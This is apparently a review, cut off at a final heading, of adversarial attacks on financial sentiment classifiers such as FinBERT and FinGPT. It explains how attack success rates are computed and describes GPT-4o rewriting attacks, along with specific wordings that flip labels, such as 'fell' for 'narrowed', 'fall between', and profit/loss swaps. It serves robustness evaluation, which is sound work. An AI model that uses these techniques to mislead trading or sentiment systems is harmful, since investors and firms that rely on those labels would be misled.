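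## How is the success of an attack counted?

Suppose a tester attacks 1,000 financial sentences, 900 of which the victim model labelled correctly. After the attack, the model mislabels 180 of the 900 and gives 30 of the other 100 a different label from before. The tester could describe this outcome in at least four ways.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | 180 / 900 | 20% |
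| Accuracy under attack | (900 − 180) / 1,000 | 72% |
| Successes over all sentences | 180 / 1,000 | 18% |
| Flip rate | (180 + 30) / 1,000 | 21% |

### What the four rates show

The attack success rate is

ASR = (texts labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it) / (texts labelled correctly before it)

The attack success rate (ASR) measures how often the attack turns a correct answer into a wrong one, but not how many answers were correct before the attack. A model that classified only ten sentences correctly, then got two of them wrong under attack, would have an ASR of 20%.

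Accuracy under attack is the share of all texts that the model labels correctly both before and after the attack. It combines the model's ordinary errors with those the attack causes, so a figure of 72% could also come from a model that started at 72% and lost nothing. The two measures are linked:

ASR = 1 − (accuracy under attack / accuracy before the attack)

Here the success rate is 1 − 72/90, or 20%. Readers can use the same formula to check published tables. *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models* (Zheng, Bao and colleagues, 2022) reports that BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell from 94.1% to 7.8% under BERT-Attack, which gives the paper's stated success rate of 91.7%.

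Dividing the successes by all 1,000 sentences groups failed attacks with sentences the classifier had already mislabeled. OpenAttack, a software toolkit, divides by every text the tester passes in, so its "attack success rate" is 20% if the tester first removes the mislabeled sentences. If the tester leaves them in, the rate is 18%, or 21% if the attack also counts changes to labels that were already wrong. Holistic AI, another toolkit, calculates "adversarial accuracy" using only the 900 correctly labeled sentences, which gives 80%. Dividing by all 1,000 would give 72%.

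The flip rate doesn't require correct labels, so a firm can measure it on this morning's news. However, it counts corrections as well as errors. Even if all 30 changed labels among the other 100 sentences were corrections, the flip rate would still be 21%.

### Which labels changed, and how far

Suppose the 900 correct sentences have the following labels after the attack.

| Correct label | Sentences | Now positive | Now neutral | Now negative | ASR |
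|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 250 | 165 | 80 | 5 | 34% |
| Neutral | 550 | 45 | 485 | 20 | 12% |
| Negative | 100 | 3 | 27 | 70 | 30% |

Only 8 of the 180 successes reverse the sentiment. A trading program might skip a purchase if the label changes from positive to neutral, but sell if it changes from positive to negative. The change to neutral is also weaker evidence of an error, because annotators often disagree about neutral sentences. A single attack success rate (ASR) counts both changes equally.

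The usual stopping rule favours small changes in sentiment. In TextAttack, an attack normally succeeds once the correct label is no longer the most probable one, so the search stops at "neutral" even if changing one more word would have produced "negative". To measure reversals properly, a tester must run a targeted attack, which succeeds only when the model gives a chosen label, and leave out sentences that already have that label.

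Mean absolute error summarises the size of the changes. With negative, neutral and positive coded as −1, 0 and 1,

MAE = (1/n) × Σ |label after the attack − correct label|

In the example, 172 sentences are off by one step and 8 by two, so the MAE is 188/900, or 0.21. If all 180 errors had been reversals, it would be 0.40. The MAE is calculated as if neutral were exactly halfway between the other two labels, and it doesn't show the direction of the errors. The average signed change is only −0.04, because most of the upward and downward errors cancel out. A fund that averages sentiment over many headlines might therefore hardly notice the errors.

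Some studies report the fall in F1. For one label,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the texts that correctly get the label, FP those that wrongly get it and FN those that wrongly lose it. Averaged over the three labels, F1 falls from 1 to 0.76 in the example. That is below the 80% of labels that survived, because the average gives the 100 negative sentences as much weight as the 550 neutral ones.

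Xie and colleagues attack only correct predictions, so their F1 also starts at 1 and doesn't measure the victim's ordinary errors. Some of their scores are also hard to explain. The two deletion attacks on FinGRU each succeeded about 10% of the time but left F1 at 0.85 and 0.91. If the set had equal numbers of rising and falling shares, F1 for rises would be between about 0.88 and 0.91, so the lower score suggests a misprint or a very uneven set.

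### Queries and changed words

Suppose each of the 180 successful attacks took 40 queries and each of the 720 failures took 100. The average is then 40 queries for successful attacks and 88 for all attacks, but the attacker sent a total of 79,200 queries, or 440 per success. The last figure is the best guide to the number of queries an attacker needs, because an attacker can't know in advance which attacks will fail.

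It isn't always clear whether a published average covers all texts or only successful attacks. OpenAttack averages over all texts. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* reports that 128 of 157 attacks succeeded, but then gives an average of 32.7 queries for "the 157 successful attacks".

The average number of words changed per success can make a better attack look worse. If one attack succeeds on 100 sentences by changing one word in each, and another does the same but also succeeds on 50 harder sentences by changing three words in each, the averages are 1 and 1.67. The second attack has the higher average even though it did at least as well on every sentence. Comparing the averages only on sentences where both attacks succeeded avoids this problem.

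### What random changes would achieve

Some predictions are so close to the boundary between two labels that almost any change flips them. An attack success rate (ASR) of 20% is impressive if random changes succeed 2% of the time, but much less so if they succeed 15% of the time.

A comparison of attacks is fair only if they use the same candidates, filters and word budget. Jin and colleagues replaced TextFooler's word ranking with a random choice of words and kept the share of changed words the same. On film reviews, the success rate against BERT fell from 87% to 21%. Yoo and colleagues used strict filters and no word limit, and found that a random order succeeded 17.6% of the time, about as often as deletion ranking. The order matters much less when an attack may change every word.

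The random attack also needs the same number of attempts. If each random change has an independent chance p of flipping a label, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a single random change succeeds 2% of the time, 50 independent random changes have a 64% chance of at least one success. Comparing an attack that makes 50 queries with a single random change would therefore credit the search method with successes that come from making more attempts.

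### Why the victim's accuracy matters

An attack success rate (ASR) is harder to interpret when the victim model is right only 60% of the time, as the best stock-movement models are. A two-label model reaches 60% accuracy if it reliably classifies 20% of texts and guesses the other 80% at random, getting half of those right. Two thirds of its correct predictions are then lucky guesses, and flipping a guess shows little about how the model interprets the text. At 95% accuracy, under the same assumptions, only about one correct prediction in 19 is a lucky guess.

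Wrong predictions also affect the result more when the model is weak. Someone posting a tweet today doesn't know tomorrow's share price, so they can't attack only the correct predictions. Suppose an attack flips 20% of the correct predictions and 20% of the wrong ones, so that the ASR is 20% for any model. A model with 95% accuracy falls to 77%, but one with 60% accuracy falls only to 56%, because many of the flips correct an error.

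### How the settings change the rate

A tester can set a stricter standard for success than a change in the predicted label. TextAttack has an option that requires the correct label's probability to fall below a chosen value. A threshold of 0.2 would give a lower success rate than stopping at the first label change, but the successful attacks would be more likely to still work after a small update to the model.

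A query limit can change which attack comes out ahead. On long Yelp reviews, Yoo and colleagues measured these results against BERT without a limit:

| Search | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words ranked once by deletion | 33.7% | 189 |
| Greedy, all positions compared at each step | 39.5% | 810 |
| Swarm search | 47.2% | 20,279 |

When the number of queries was limited, searches that rank the words only once did well at low limits, but the slower greedy and beam searches overtook them as the limit rose.

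*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* removed its stricter TextFooler filters one at a time. The success rate on film reviews was 10.6% with all the filters, 11.6% without the grammar check, 28.7% without the sentence-similarity threshold, and 52.9% without the word-similarity threshold. Because filters can change the success rate this much, TextAttack's developers advise against directly comparing the ready-made attacks in their library.

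The ASR also depends on which sentences are attacked. In the three-label example, 61% of the attacked sentences are neutral, and these are the hardest to flip. If each label had the same number of sentences and kept its own success rate, the overall ASR would be 25% instead of 20%. Excluding sentences that the attack isn't allowed to change would also raise the ASR, to 22.5% if there were 100 of them among the 900.

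### Drawing a curve

Plotting success against budget avoids having to choose a single limit on the number of changed words. For each correctly labelled sentence, the tester records the smallest number of changed words at which the attack succeeded. The curve's height at a budget of b words is the share of these sentences for which the attack succeeded with b or fewer changed words. Suppose that 63 of the 180 successes needed one changed word, 54 two, 36 three and 27 four, and that the tester also ran random changes under the same limits.

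| Word budget | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 7% | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| Random changes | 3% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

TextFooler needs only one run per sentence, because the order in which it changes words doesn't depend on the budget. A solver such as JO uses the budget in its calculations, so the tester has to run it again for each budget. A success with one changed word also counts at every larger budget, even if the runs at those budgets fail, so the success rate should never drop as the budget grows.

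A tester can also plot the attack success rate (ASR) against the number of queries. If the curves of two attacks cross, neither attack is better at every budget. The tester should also report the margin of error. For an ASR of 20% on 900 sentences, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 900), or 1.3 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 2.6 points either way.

### How often one word is enough

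The first point on such a curve can be surprisingly high. In *Single Word Change Is All You Need* (*Expert Systems*, 42(8)), Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2025) counted how many successful examples from three standard attacks on BERT had only one changed word. BAE and CLARE take their candidates from a language model.

| Attack | News topics: ASR | News topics: successes with one change | Film reviews: ASR | Film reviews: successes with one change |
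|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 65.2% | 17.0% | 72.4% | 49.2% |
| BAE | 19.3% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 66.6% |
| CLARE | 84.4% | 38.6% | 90.0% | 66.2% |

In MIT's *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (2025), co-author Kalyan Veeramachaneni says that successful attacks changed a single word "most of the time". That is true of BAE and CLARE on film reviews, but not of the other four results.

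These shares probably understate how vulnerable the classifier is to one-word changes, because the standard attacks don't try all of them before changing a second word. Xu and colleagues built an attack that replaces exactly one word, choosing from the 50 words that flip the most texts. The new word doesn't have to be a synonym, but the similarity between the original and altered sentences must be above 0.8. The attack succeeded on 82.7% of the news items and 93.5% of the film reviews.

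They also propose a measure of robustness, ρ. For each word w in the model's vocabulary, κ(w) is the share of correctly classified texts that the model gets wrong when w replaces one of their words, at whichever position works. Then

ρ = 1 − average of κ(w) over the vocabulary

If a vocabulary had three words with κ of 0.5, 0.1 and 0, the average would be 0.2 and ρ would be 0.8. For BERT, testing every word at every position gave a ρ of 90.9% on news topics and 83.8% on film reviews. These tests took 197 and 115 hours on one graphics processor, so Xu and colleagues offer a faster estimate that uses gradients to pick the most promising replacements and tests only those. This estimate can miss flips and so overstate ρ.

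ρ can be high even when an attacker can flip every text. If 300 words in a vocabulary of 30,000 could each flip every text, ρ would still be 99%. The measure also ignores meaning. A financial classifier should change its label when "fell" replaces "rose", but that lowers ρ, so a classifier with a perfect ρ would miss such changes in meaning. Xu and colleagues did not test financial sentiment, and a version for finance would have to restrict the vocabulary to replacements that keep the correct label.

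### What a reported rate must state

- The victim model's version and its accuracy before the attack.
- How many texts the tester attacked, how they chose them, and how many had each label.
- The formula for the rate and the counts behind it.
- Whether the altered text replaced the original or joined it, and what access the attacker had.
- The source of the candidates and the threshold of every filter.
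- The word budget, query limit, stopping rule and number of restarts.
- The success rate of random changes under the same limits.
- The number of flips between each pair of labels.
- The margin of error.

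## Which wordings mislead FinBERT and FinGPT?

Most wordings known to mislead FinBERT and FinGPT involve direction words such as "rose", "fell" and "narrowed". The evidence comes from two attacks in which a language model rewrites whole sentences, and from a test that swaps single nouns.

### Rewrites that defeat a word list

In *Sentiment spin*, Leippold (2023) used GPT-3 to reword financial sentences so that keyword-based classifiers would mislabel them. The working-paper version (2023) reports a success rate of close to 99% on the negative sentences in Financial PhraseBank.

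An unlisted synonym can defeat a word list, as "slide" did when it replaced "drop". A language model can also rewrite a sentence to avoid listed words. It could turn "The company made a heavy loss" into "The company spent far more than it earned", which scores as neutral if the list contains none of its words. A plain count also gives each negative word the same weight whatever surrounds it, so there are no interactions like the one between "plunged" and "slumped". An attacker can therefore remove the listed words one at a time and know that every removal helps.

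Word lists made for finance don't solve this problem. According to the CFA Institute, Loughran and McDonald found that about two thirds of the words that standard dictionaries class as negative, such as "liability", are not negative in financial texts. Dropping these words prevents false alarms, but any list will still miss bad news phrased in words it doesn't contain.

The 99% may somewhat overstate the attack's effect, because word lists do badly on negative sentences even without an attack. Bisharat and Hean measured an F1 of only 32.1% for the Loughran–McDonald list on PhraseBank's unaltered negative sentences. If the 99% includes sentences that the lists had already mislabelled, the attack did not cause those errors.

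Leippold also reported that context-aware models such as BERT "remain robust". This is plausible for rewrites meant to avoid listed words, since the new sentence still describes bad news and the model can detect that from context. The finding is much weaker evidence of robustness to rewrites selected to mislead the context-aware model itself.

### Rewrites selected with the victim's help

Leippold and Can Turetken tried exactly that against FinBERT and FinGPT, with GPT-4o as the rewriter. Their study appeared as a working paper in 2024 and in the *Journal of Banking & Finance* in 2026. A review of the article by tommijohnsen, in *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, describes the procedure:

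1. GPT-4o writes 25 versions of a sentence, with instructions to keep its meaning and facts.
2. A program gives each version x′ a score, R(x′) = sim_G(x, x′) / sim_V(x, x′). Here sim_G is the similarity of the two texts according to GPT-4o, and sim_V is their similarity according to the victim model.
3. The attack takes the three versions with the highest scores, has GPT-4o check that the sentiment is unchanged, and tries them on the victim.

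For example, suppose GPT-4o's similarity is 0.95 for one version and 0.93 for another, while the victim's is 0.90 and 0.62. Dividing GPT-4o's similarity by the victim's gives scores of 1.06 and 1.50, so the attack prefers the second version, which is close to the original by GPT-4o's measure but far from it by the victim's. But a high score doesn't guarantee that a version is close to the original. One with similarities of 0.60 and 0.30 would score 2.0 and beat both. The attack therefore depends heavily on the sentiment check, which is performed by the same model that wrote the sentences.

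The ratio also indicates only indirectly whether the label will change, because a text can move far in the victim's vector space without getting closer to another label. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* measured this for FinBERT with rewrites from the same attack. For a given change in meaning, the largest possible shift in FinBERT's internal vector was typically about five times the largest shift towards a different label. An attacker who can see FinBERT's last layer could instead score rewrites by how far they shift the vector towards a different label.

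GPT-4o is allowed to reorder the sentence and change any number of words, so the success rates can't be compared with those of word-level attacks such as TextFooler.

### What access the attack needs

Leippold and Can Turetken call their attack white-box, while tommijohnsen calls it "pure black-box". It requires more than score-based access, because the denominator of its ratio uses the victim's own vectors for both texts, which a service that returns only labels or probabilities does not supply. It requires less access than HotFlip, because it uses no gradients and, as Can Türetken (2024) notes in *An Adversarial Attack Approach on Financial LLMs Driven by Embedding-Similarity Optimization*, the master's thesis behind the article, needs no correct labels.

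This requirement is easy to meet in practice, because anyone can run FinBERT and open versions of FinGPT on their own machine. An outsider who sees only the predicted labels could skip the ratio and submit all 25 rewrites.

### How often the labels changed

The figures here are those in tommijohnsen's review.

| Measure | FinBERT | FinGPT |
|---|---|---|
| PhraseBank: accuracy before | 97.2% | 99.2% |
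| PhraseBank: accuracy after | 71.0% | 78.5% |
| PhraseBank: labels flipped | 30% | 22% |
| Twitter Financial News Sentiment: labels flipped | 54% | low forties |
| SEntFiN: labels flipped | 50% | low forties |

FinBERT's accuracy before the attack exactly matches what Bisharat and Hean measured on the sentences where all annotators agreed, so the attack probably used those sentences too. FinGPT's 99.2% is also believable for that set, since Karaoglu and Gowda measured 92.0% on the wider set, where only half the annotators had to agree.

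The accuracy figures and flip rates are consistent if they cover the same sentences. FinBERT's accuracy fell by 26.2 points, while 30% of its labels changed. The difference must come from the 2.8% of sentences that FinBERT misclassified before the attack, some of which the rewriting corrected. So 27% to 28% of all sentences went from right to wrong, for a standard attack success rate of about 28% or 29%. FinGPT's is about 21%.

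A second account of the study, klementoninvesting's *tripping up sentiment indicators*, puts FinGPT's average flip rate at about 40% and its average accuracy loss at about 20% across the three datasets. The review's figures for FinGPT imply an average flip rate closer to 35%.

Better support comes from *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry*, which used the same attack to generate new rewrites of 185 PhraseBank sentences that FinBERT labels correctly and whose annotators all agreed. When four rewrites per sentence were drawn at random, at least one changed the label for about 11% of the sentences. The share rose to about 31% with 25 rewrites and to 39% with every available rewrite (usually about 35). The 31% figure has a standard error of 3.4 points, so it is consistent with a success rate of 28% or 29% in the original study.

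The comparison also suggests that the ratio is a good way to select rewrites. Three rewrites selected by it did nearly as well as 25 random ones, and more than twice as well as four random ones. The comparison is rough, because the new test filtered rewrites by a different measure of similarity and its description includes no sentiment check. The description also gives a sample of 184 for a correlation "over inputs that flip", which is puzzling because 39% of 185 sentences is about 72.

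That correlation comes from an attempt to predict which sentences are vulnerable. For each sentence, *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry* takes the gap in raw score between the correct label and its nearest rival, and divides it by the largest shift towards the rival that a small change in meaning could cause. Sentences with a low ratio should be easier to flip. When one sentence flipped within a moderate distance and another did not, the one that flipped had the lower ratio 91% of the time. But the ratio was calculated from the same rewrites whose effects it was used to predict, so a test on fresh rewrites would be more convincing.

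The two victim models err in different directions. FinGPT mostly errs toward neutral. On the Twitter data, 35% of its positive labels became neutral, as did 36% on SEntFiN, and fewer than 11% became negative. FinBERT's flips are more varied, and tommijohnsen reports that over 20% went from positive to negative on PhraseBank. This could mean 20% of the flips or 20% of the positive sentences, but either way it is about 5% or 6% of the whole set.

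Can Türetken expresses the same difference as a mean absolute error, which reaches 0.67 for FinBERT and 0.48 for FinGPT. If the 0.67 comes from the Twitter data, where 54% of FinBERT's labels changed, about 13% of all labels must have switched between positive and negative.

### Three weak points

According to the review, Leippold and Can Turetken traced the successful rewrites to three recurring weaknesses. The review does not give the number of flips each one explains.

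One wording that misleads FinBERT and FinGPT is a comparison without a direction word. Both models rely on words such as "up" and "fell" to tell which way a figure has moved. A rewrite can put the earlier figure first and replace "rose to" with "reached", as in the invented sentence "From EUR 112m a year earlier, operating profit reached EUR 145m". Readers can still see the growth by comparing the two figures, but the models tend not to compare them. Araci noticed the same fault in FinBERT in 2019.

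The review's opening example doesn't fit this explanation. It changes "Operating profit rose 10 percent to EUR 566 million from EUR 515 million" to "Operating profit increased to EUR 566 million, up from EUR 515 million", and says that a leading model can label the new version neutral. The new version has two direction words, "increased" and "up", but omits "10 percent". Either the example is only an illustration, or missing direction words don't explain all such errors.

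Sentences about shrinking losses cause a different error. Financial writers often report good news by combining a word for decline with a word for something bad, as in "narrowed its net loss" or "deficit shrank". FinBERT can correctly label such a sentence as positive, but it switches to negative when "fell" or "dropped" replaces "narrowed", even though the news is equally good.

Finally, a single trigger word can outweigh its context. A forecast that sales will "be between" EUR 950 million and EUR 1 billion is neutral if the text gives no earlier figure. If the forecast uses "fall between" instead, FinBERT labels it negative, even though "fall" here only places the figure within a range.

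Although these findings come from free rewriting, two of the three wordings need only one changed word, so they are relevant to word-level attacks. A standard attack could easily miss them. TextFooler would never replace "be" with "fall", because "be" is a stop word and the two are not synonyms. It could replace "narrowed" with "fell" only if "fell" were in the candidate set for "narrowed". Even if TextFooler has a low success rate on FinBERT, one-word changes it never tried may still mislead the model. A tester can add such pairs by hand and restrict each to the nouns for which it preserves the meaning.

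### Swapping "profit" for "loss"

Cioboata and Bildea tested FinBERT for the opposite fault, keeping its label when the meaning has changed. They started with 657 sentences from PhraseBank, SEntFiN and the Twitter dataset. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, selected 317 that named a company or other entity, gave a figure for its performance and had a clear sentiment. Gemini then replaced the key financial terms with their opposites from a list and left the numbers, dates and names unchanged.

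FinBERT gave the same label before and after the swap for 288 of the 317 sentences. Cioboata and Bildea call this a 90.85% attack success rate, although that term usually means the share of inputs whose label changes.

Three of the pairs show how the swaps work:

| Swap | FinBERT before | FinBERT after |
|---|---|---|
| "earnings" dropped → "losses" dropped | negative | negative |
| operating "profit" rose → operating "cost" rose | positive | positive |
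| operating "profit" grew → operating "loss" grew | positive | negative |

FinBERT missed the clear reversal in the top row. The middle row is less clear-cut. Higher costs are unwelcome on their own, but they often accompany growth, so an annotator judging only the sentence might reasonably choose neutral. "Positive" still looks wrong, but the sentence is not the exact opposite of the original.

Another problem is that the definition of success compares FinBERT's labels before and after the swap but doesn't check whether either is correct. For example, if FinBERT wrongly labels "net loss fell" as negative and keeps that label when the swap produces "net profit fell", the attack counts as successful even though the second label is correct.

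Cioboata and Bildea do not report having people relabel the altered sentences, which would have shown how many such cases there are. The main finding would hold even if there were many. If the correct label changed in only half of the sentences, about 159, and all 29 of FinBERT's label changes were among them, FinBERT would still have missed 130 of the 159, or 82%. The exact figure of 90.85% is not very reliable, but FinBERT clearly misses most of these swaps.

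Cioboata and Bildea write that the attack worked best on positive sentences, but their table shows a lower success rate for positive sentences (191 of 213, or 89.67%) than for negative ones (94 of 100, or 94%). The gap of 4.3 points is only about 1.2 standard errors, so it could be due to chance and doesn't establish that the attack works better on negative sentences.

### How one model can have both faults

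FinBERT overreacts to "fell" and underreacts to "losses", and giving too much weight to the verb would produce both errors. The correct label depends on the combination of verb and noun: a rise is good for profit and bad for a loss. Suppose a simple classifier instead adds up separate contributions:

score = a·v + b·n + c

Here v is 1 for "rose" and −1 for "fell", n is 1 for "profit" and −1 for "loss", and a positive score means a positive label. With a = 2, b = 0.5 and c = 0, the classifier gives these results:

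| Phrase | Score | Its label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| profit rose | 2.5 | positive | positive |
| profit fell | −1.5 | negative | negative |
| loss rose | 1.5 | positive | negative |
| loss fell | −2.5 | negative | positive |

Changing the verb moves the score by 4 and always flips the label. Changing the noun moves it by 1 and never does.

No choice of a, b and c gets all four phrases right. "Profit rose" and "loss fell" both need positive scores, and their scores add up to 2c, so c would have to be positive. "Profit fell" and "loss rose" both need negative scores, which also add up to 2c, so c would have to be negative. A classifier can get all four right only by treating the verb and noun together, for example with a term for v·n.

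FinBERT's layers can combine words in this way, and evidently they sometimes do, since FinBERT labels "operating loss grew" as negative. But training may do little to make them do so consistently. If nine in ten training sentences concern profit, sales or something else that investors want to increase, a rule based on the verb alone is right 90% of the time. FinBERT may have learned familiar phrases such as "narrowed its net loss" as exceptions and otherwise rely on the verb. That would explain why replacing "narrowed" with the more common "fell" changes a correct label to an incorrect one.

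Cioboata and Bildea similarly suggest an explanation based on FinBERT's attention (the weights with which it mixes information from different words), which they think favors verbs and figures over nouns. They infer this from the labels and leave detailed measurement of the attention weights to later work. They also checked whether changing the number of tokens mattered. Labels stayed the same for 91.67% of sentences whose token count changed, close to the 90.82% for the rest. But only about 12 sentences changed length, so this is weak evidence that token count has no effect.

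A cleaner experiment would cross the two kinds of swap, testing all four combinations of verb and noun for each sentence. *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026), a benchmark for detecting financial misinformation, supplies suitable pairs of opposite verbs, such as "rise" and "fall" or "climb" and "drop". Some of its other pairs, such as "improve" and "soften", are not exact opposites, so a tester would have to leave them out.

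### Do general-purpose models make the same errors?

tommijohnsen argues that the leading general-purpose models read financial text where FinBERT only matches patterns, but the review cites no test of such a model on the rewritten sentences. GPT-4o's own role in the attack can't serve as one. The attack accepts a rewrite only if GPT-4o judges its sentiment unchanged, so GPT-4o would do well on the accepted rewrites by construction.

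Some recent studies are relevant but don't answer the question. *Beyond Sentiment* (2026) presents headlines for which FinBERT's word-driven label conflicts with a LLaMA model's reading of the event, and the market then moved as LLaMA's reading implied. These headlines were chosen to show the conflict, so they don't indicate how often LLaMA is wrong when the two models disagree. *Reasoning or Overthinking* (2025) compares GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3-mini under different prompts, but on unaltered PhraseBank sentences.

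Bisharat and Hean sorted the original PhraseBank sentences by whether they contained negations, expressions of uncertainty or financial jargon. Small general-purpose models, with one to seven billion parameters, generally made more errors in these groups than the finance-specific models did. But several of the finance-specific models, including FinBERT, had trained on PhraseBank, so the result doesn't show that they handle such wording better. The sorting also relied on keyword lists, which would miss a phrase like "deficit shrank" unless one of its words was listed.

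Some evidence suggests that general-purpose models can also overreact to single words. *SenseAI* (2026), a dataset of a language model's financial judgments with human corrections, reports that the model was oversensitive to qualifying words in the news. It tended towards hedged labels such as "slightly bullish" even when the news pointed strongly in one direction. This resembles FinGPT's shifts to neutral more than FinBERT's reversals. However, the finding comes from ordinary news rather than matched pairs of wordings, so it can't show how much a given qualifier changed the label.

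Running a current model on Cioboata and Bildea's 317 pairs would take 634 queries. At the prices and speeds Liu and colleagues recorded for GPT-6 Luna, that would cost about three cents at most and take seven minutes. People would first have to label the altered sentences, which would be most of the work.

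## How is perceptibility measured, and do readers notice the changes?

Perceptibility covers whether the meaning stays the same, whether the text reads naturally, and whether a reader would suspect tampering. A text can pass on one and fail on another. In an example from *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024), replacing "destroy" with "save" sounds more natural than replacing it with "knock", but it reverses the meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* gives a line of Shakespeare that begins "Am I gonna" instead of "Shall I", which keeps the meaning and grammar but may well make a reader suspect tampering. When Cioboata and Bildea swap "profit" for "loss", the sentence can stay fluent while reporting the opposite result.

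Studies also define preserving meaning differently. Some test whether readers would still choose the same label, and others test whether the text still says the same thing. Changing "profit rose 10%" to "profit rose 12%" keeps the label but makes the report false.

### What each measure can detect

| Measure | What it indicates | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of words changed | Size of the edit | One word that reverses the news |
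| Sentence-embedding similarity | Meaning | Reversals that keep most of the wording |
| Perplexity | Naturalness | Fluent but false statements |
| Grammar checker | Naturalness | Correct but absurd wording |
| Rating by a language model | Whatever the prompt asks about | Anything that model misreads |
| Human judgement | All three properties, if asked about separately | Changes that hurried readers skip |

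Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a text. For N words it is

(p_1 × p_2 × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

where p_i is the probability the model gives to word i after reading the words before it. If four words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01, the perplexity is 10. Replacing the last word with one whose probability is 0.0001 raises it to about 32. However, "rose" and "fell" are both quite likely after "operating profit", so swapping them changes the perplexity very little.

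Grammar checkers catch many clumsy replacements. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* reports that 50% of TextFooler's altered texts had more errors than the originals, as counted by LanguageTool. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as "a" before a plural noun. But a checker does not flag a grammatical but nonsensical sentence such as "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants", an altered text printed in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025).

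### Why similarity scores miss reversals

A simple calculation shows the problem. Suppose a program represents a sentence by the average of its n word vectors, all of equal length and at right angles to one another. Replacing one word then gives a cosine similarity of

(n − 1 + c) / n

where c is the cosine between the old word and the new one. For a ten-word sentence, the similarity is 0.90 even if the two words have nothing in common (c = 0). If "rose" and "fell" have a cosine of 0.8, it is 0.98. In a 50-word text, any single replacement with c of at least 0 leaves the similarity at 0.98 or higher.

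Modern sentence encoders do more than average word vectors, but they can fail in the same way. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a program that uses cosine similarity to check whether a rewritten instruction keeps its meaning. The program caught none of the 56 rewrites that broke the meaning. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" still gave a similarity of 0.96. A stricter cutoff would not have solved the problem, because the rewrites that broke the meaning scored between 0.83 and 1.00 and the faithful ones between 0.87 and 0.99.

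Frias explains that a reversal usually changes a word or two, while a faithful restatement may change nearly every word. In his examples, reversals shared about 72% of their distinct words with the original, while full restatements shared only 6%. The program also did especially badly on changed quantities, which is worrying for text full of figures.

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) has a similar example, a long sentence saying that grant funding "may be available". Adding "very well" after "may" gave a similarity of 0.96, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. In a small biomedical test, *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021) also found higher average similarity for negated and opposite sentences than for pairs that experts considered very similar.

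Some encoders are better at telling reversals from paraphrases. When both shared the same number of words with the original, Frias's two best encoders scored the paraphrase higher 79% to 90% of the time. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) found that larger embedding models generally handle negation better, with some exceptions. Frias's test sets were small and contained no financial news, so a tester would have to check an encoder on pairs such as "profit rose" and "profit fell" before relying on it.

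Financial language makes the task harder at the level of single words too. *Identifying Metaphoric Antonyms in a Corpus Analysis of Finance Articles* (2012) gives similarity scores of 0.99 for "drop" and "rise", 0.98 for "climb" and "fall", and 0.94 for "gain" and "lose". *Do Word Embeddings Really Understand Loughran-McDonald's Polarities?* (2021) found that vectors trained on headlines separated positive from negative finance words less well than vectors trained on full articles. It suggests this is because headlines put positive and negative words into the same short sentence patterns.

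### The estimate that 96% to 99% of attacks fail

Hauser and colleagues examined four attacks on BERT: TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE. The attacked models classified AG News items by topic and Yelp reviews by sentiment. On 1,000 texts from each dataset, the attacks' success rates ranged from 14% for BAE on AG News to 93% for BERT-Attack on Yelp.

They then took 100 word replacements from each attack and showed paid online workers the text around each one before and after the change, with the changed word highlighted. Five workers rated how strongly they agreed that each replacement preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 5 meant "somewhat agree".

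| Attack | Average rating | Replacements rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% |

BAE did worst even though it had the strictest sentence-similarity threshold, 0.936. PWWS did much better, at 3.83, when a separate set of its word pairs appeared without context. This suggests that its dictionary often supplies a synonym for the wrong sense of a word.

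Hauser and colleagues calculated the figure of 96% to 99% from these ratings. If a share q of an attack's replacements is acceptable and the attack changes i words, the chance that all of them are acceptable is roughly q^i. For TextFooler, q is 0.24, which gives 24% for one change, 6% for two and 1.4% for three. They weighted these chances by how often each attack changed each number of words, and estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successes preserved the meaning, slightly fewer of PWWS's, under 2% of BERT-Attack's and about 1% of BAE's.

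The workers never rated whole altered texts, so the result depends on treating the replacements as independent. Hauser and colleagues think this assumption makes the attacks look better than they are, because readers probably become less forgiving as changes accumulate. But it could also make the attacks look worse, because if bad replacements cluster in certain texts, more texts are free of them than the formula implies. For an attack limited to one word, the 24% is a better guide than the 4%.

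Hauser and colleagues also raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds and measured its success rate again.

| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 7.5% | 11.1% |

The standard version of TextFooler, with nominally the same thresholds as the 0.5 and 0.88 row, succeeded 85.0% and 90.5% of the time. The results differ because standard TextFooler compares each new version of the text with the previous version, so the text can drift a little at every step. Hauser and colleagues always compared it with the original.

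Workers' ratings generally rose with both similarity scores, so stricter thresholds remove many bad replacements, but they don't guarantee that a particular replacement is good.

### Why TextFooler's own test was so favourable

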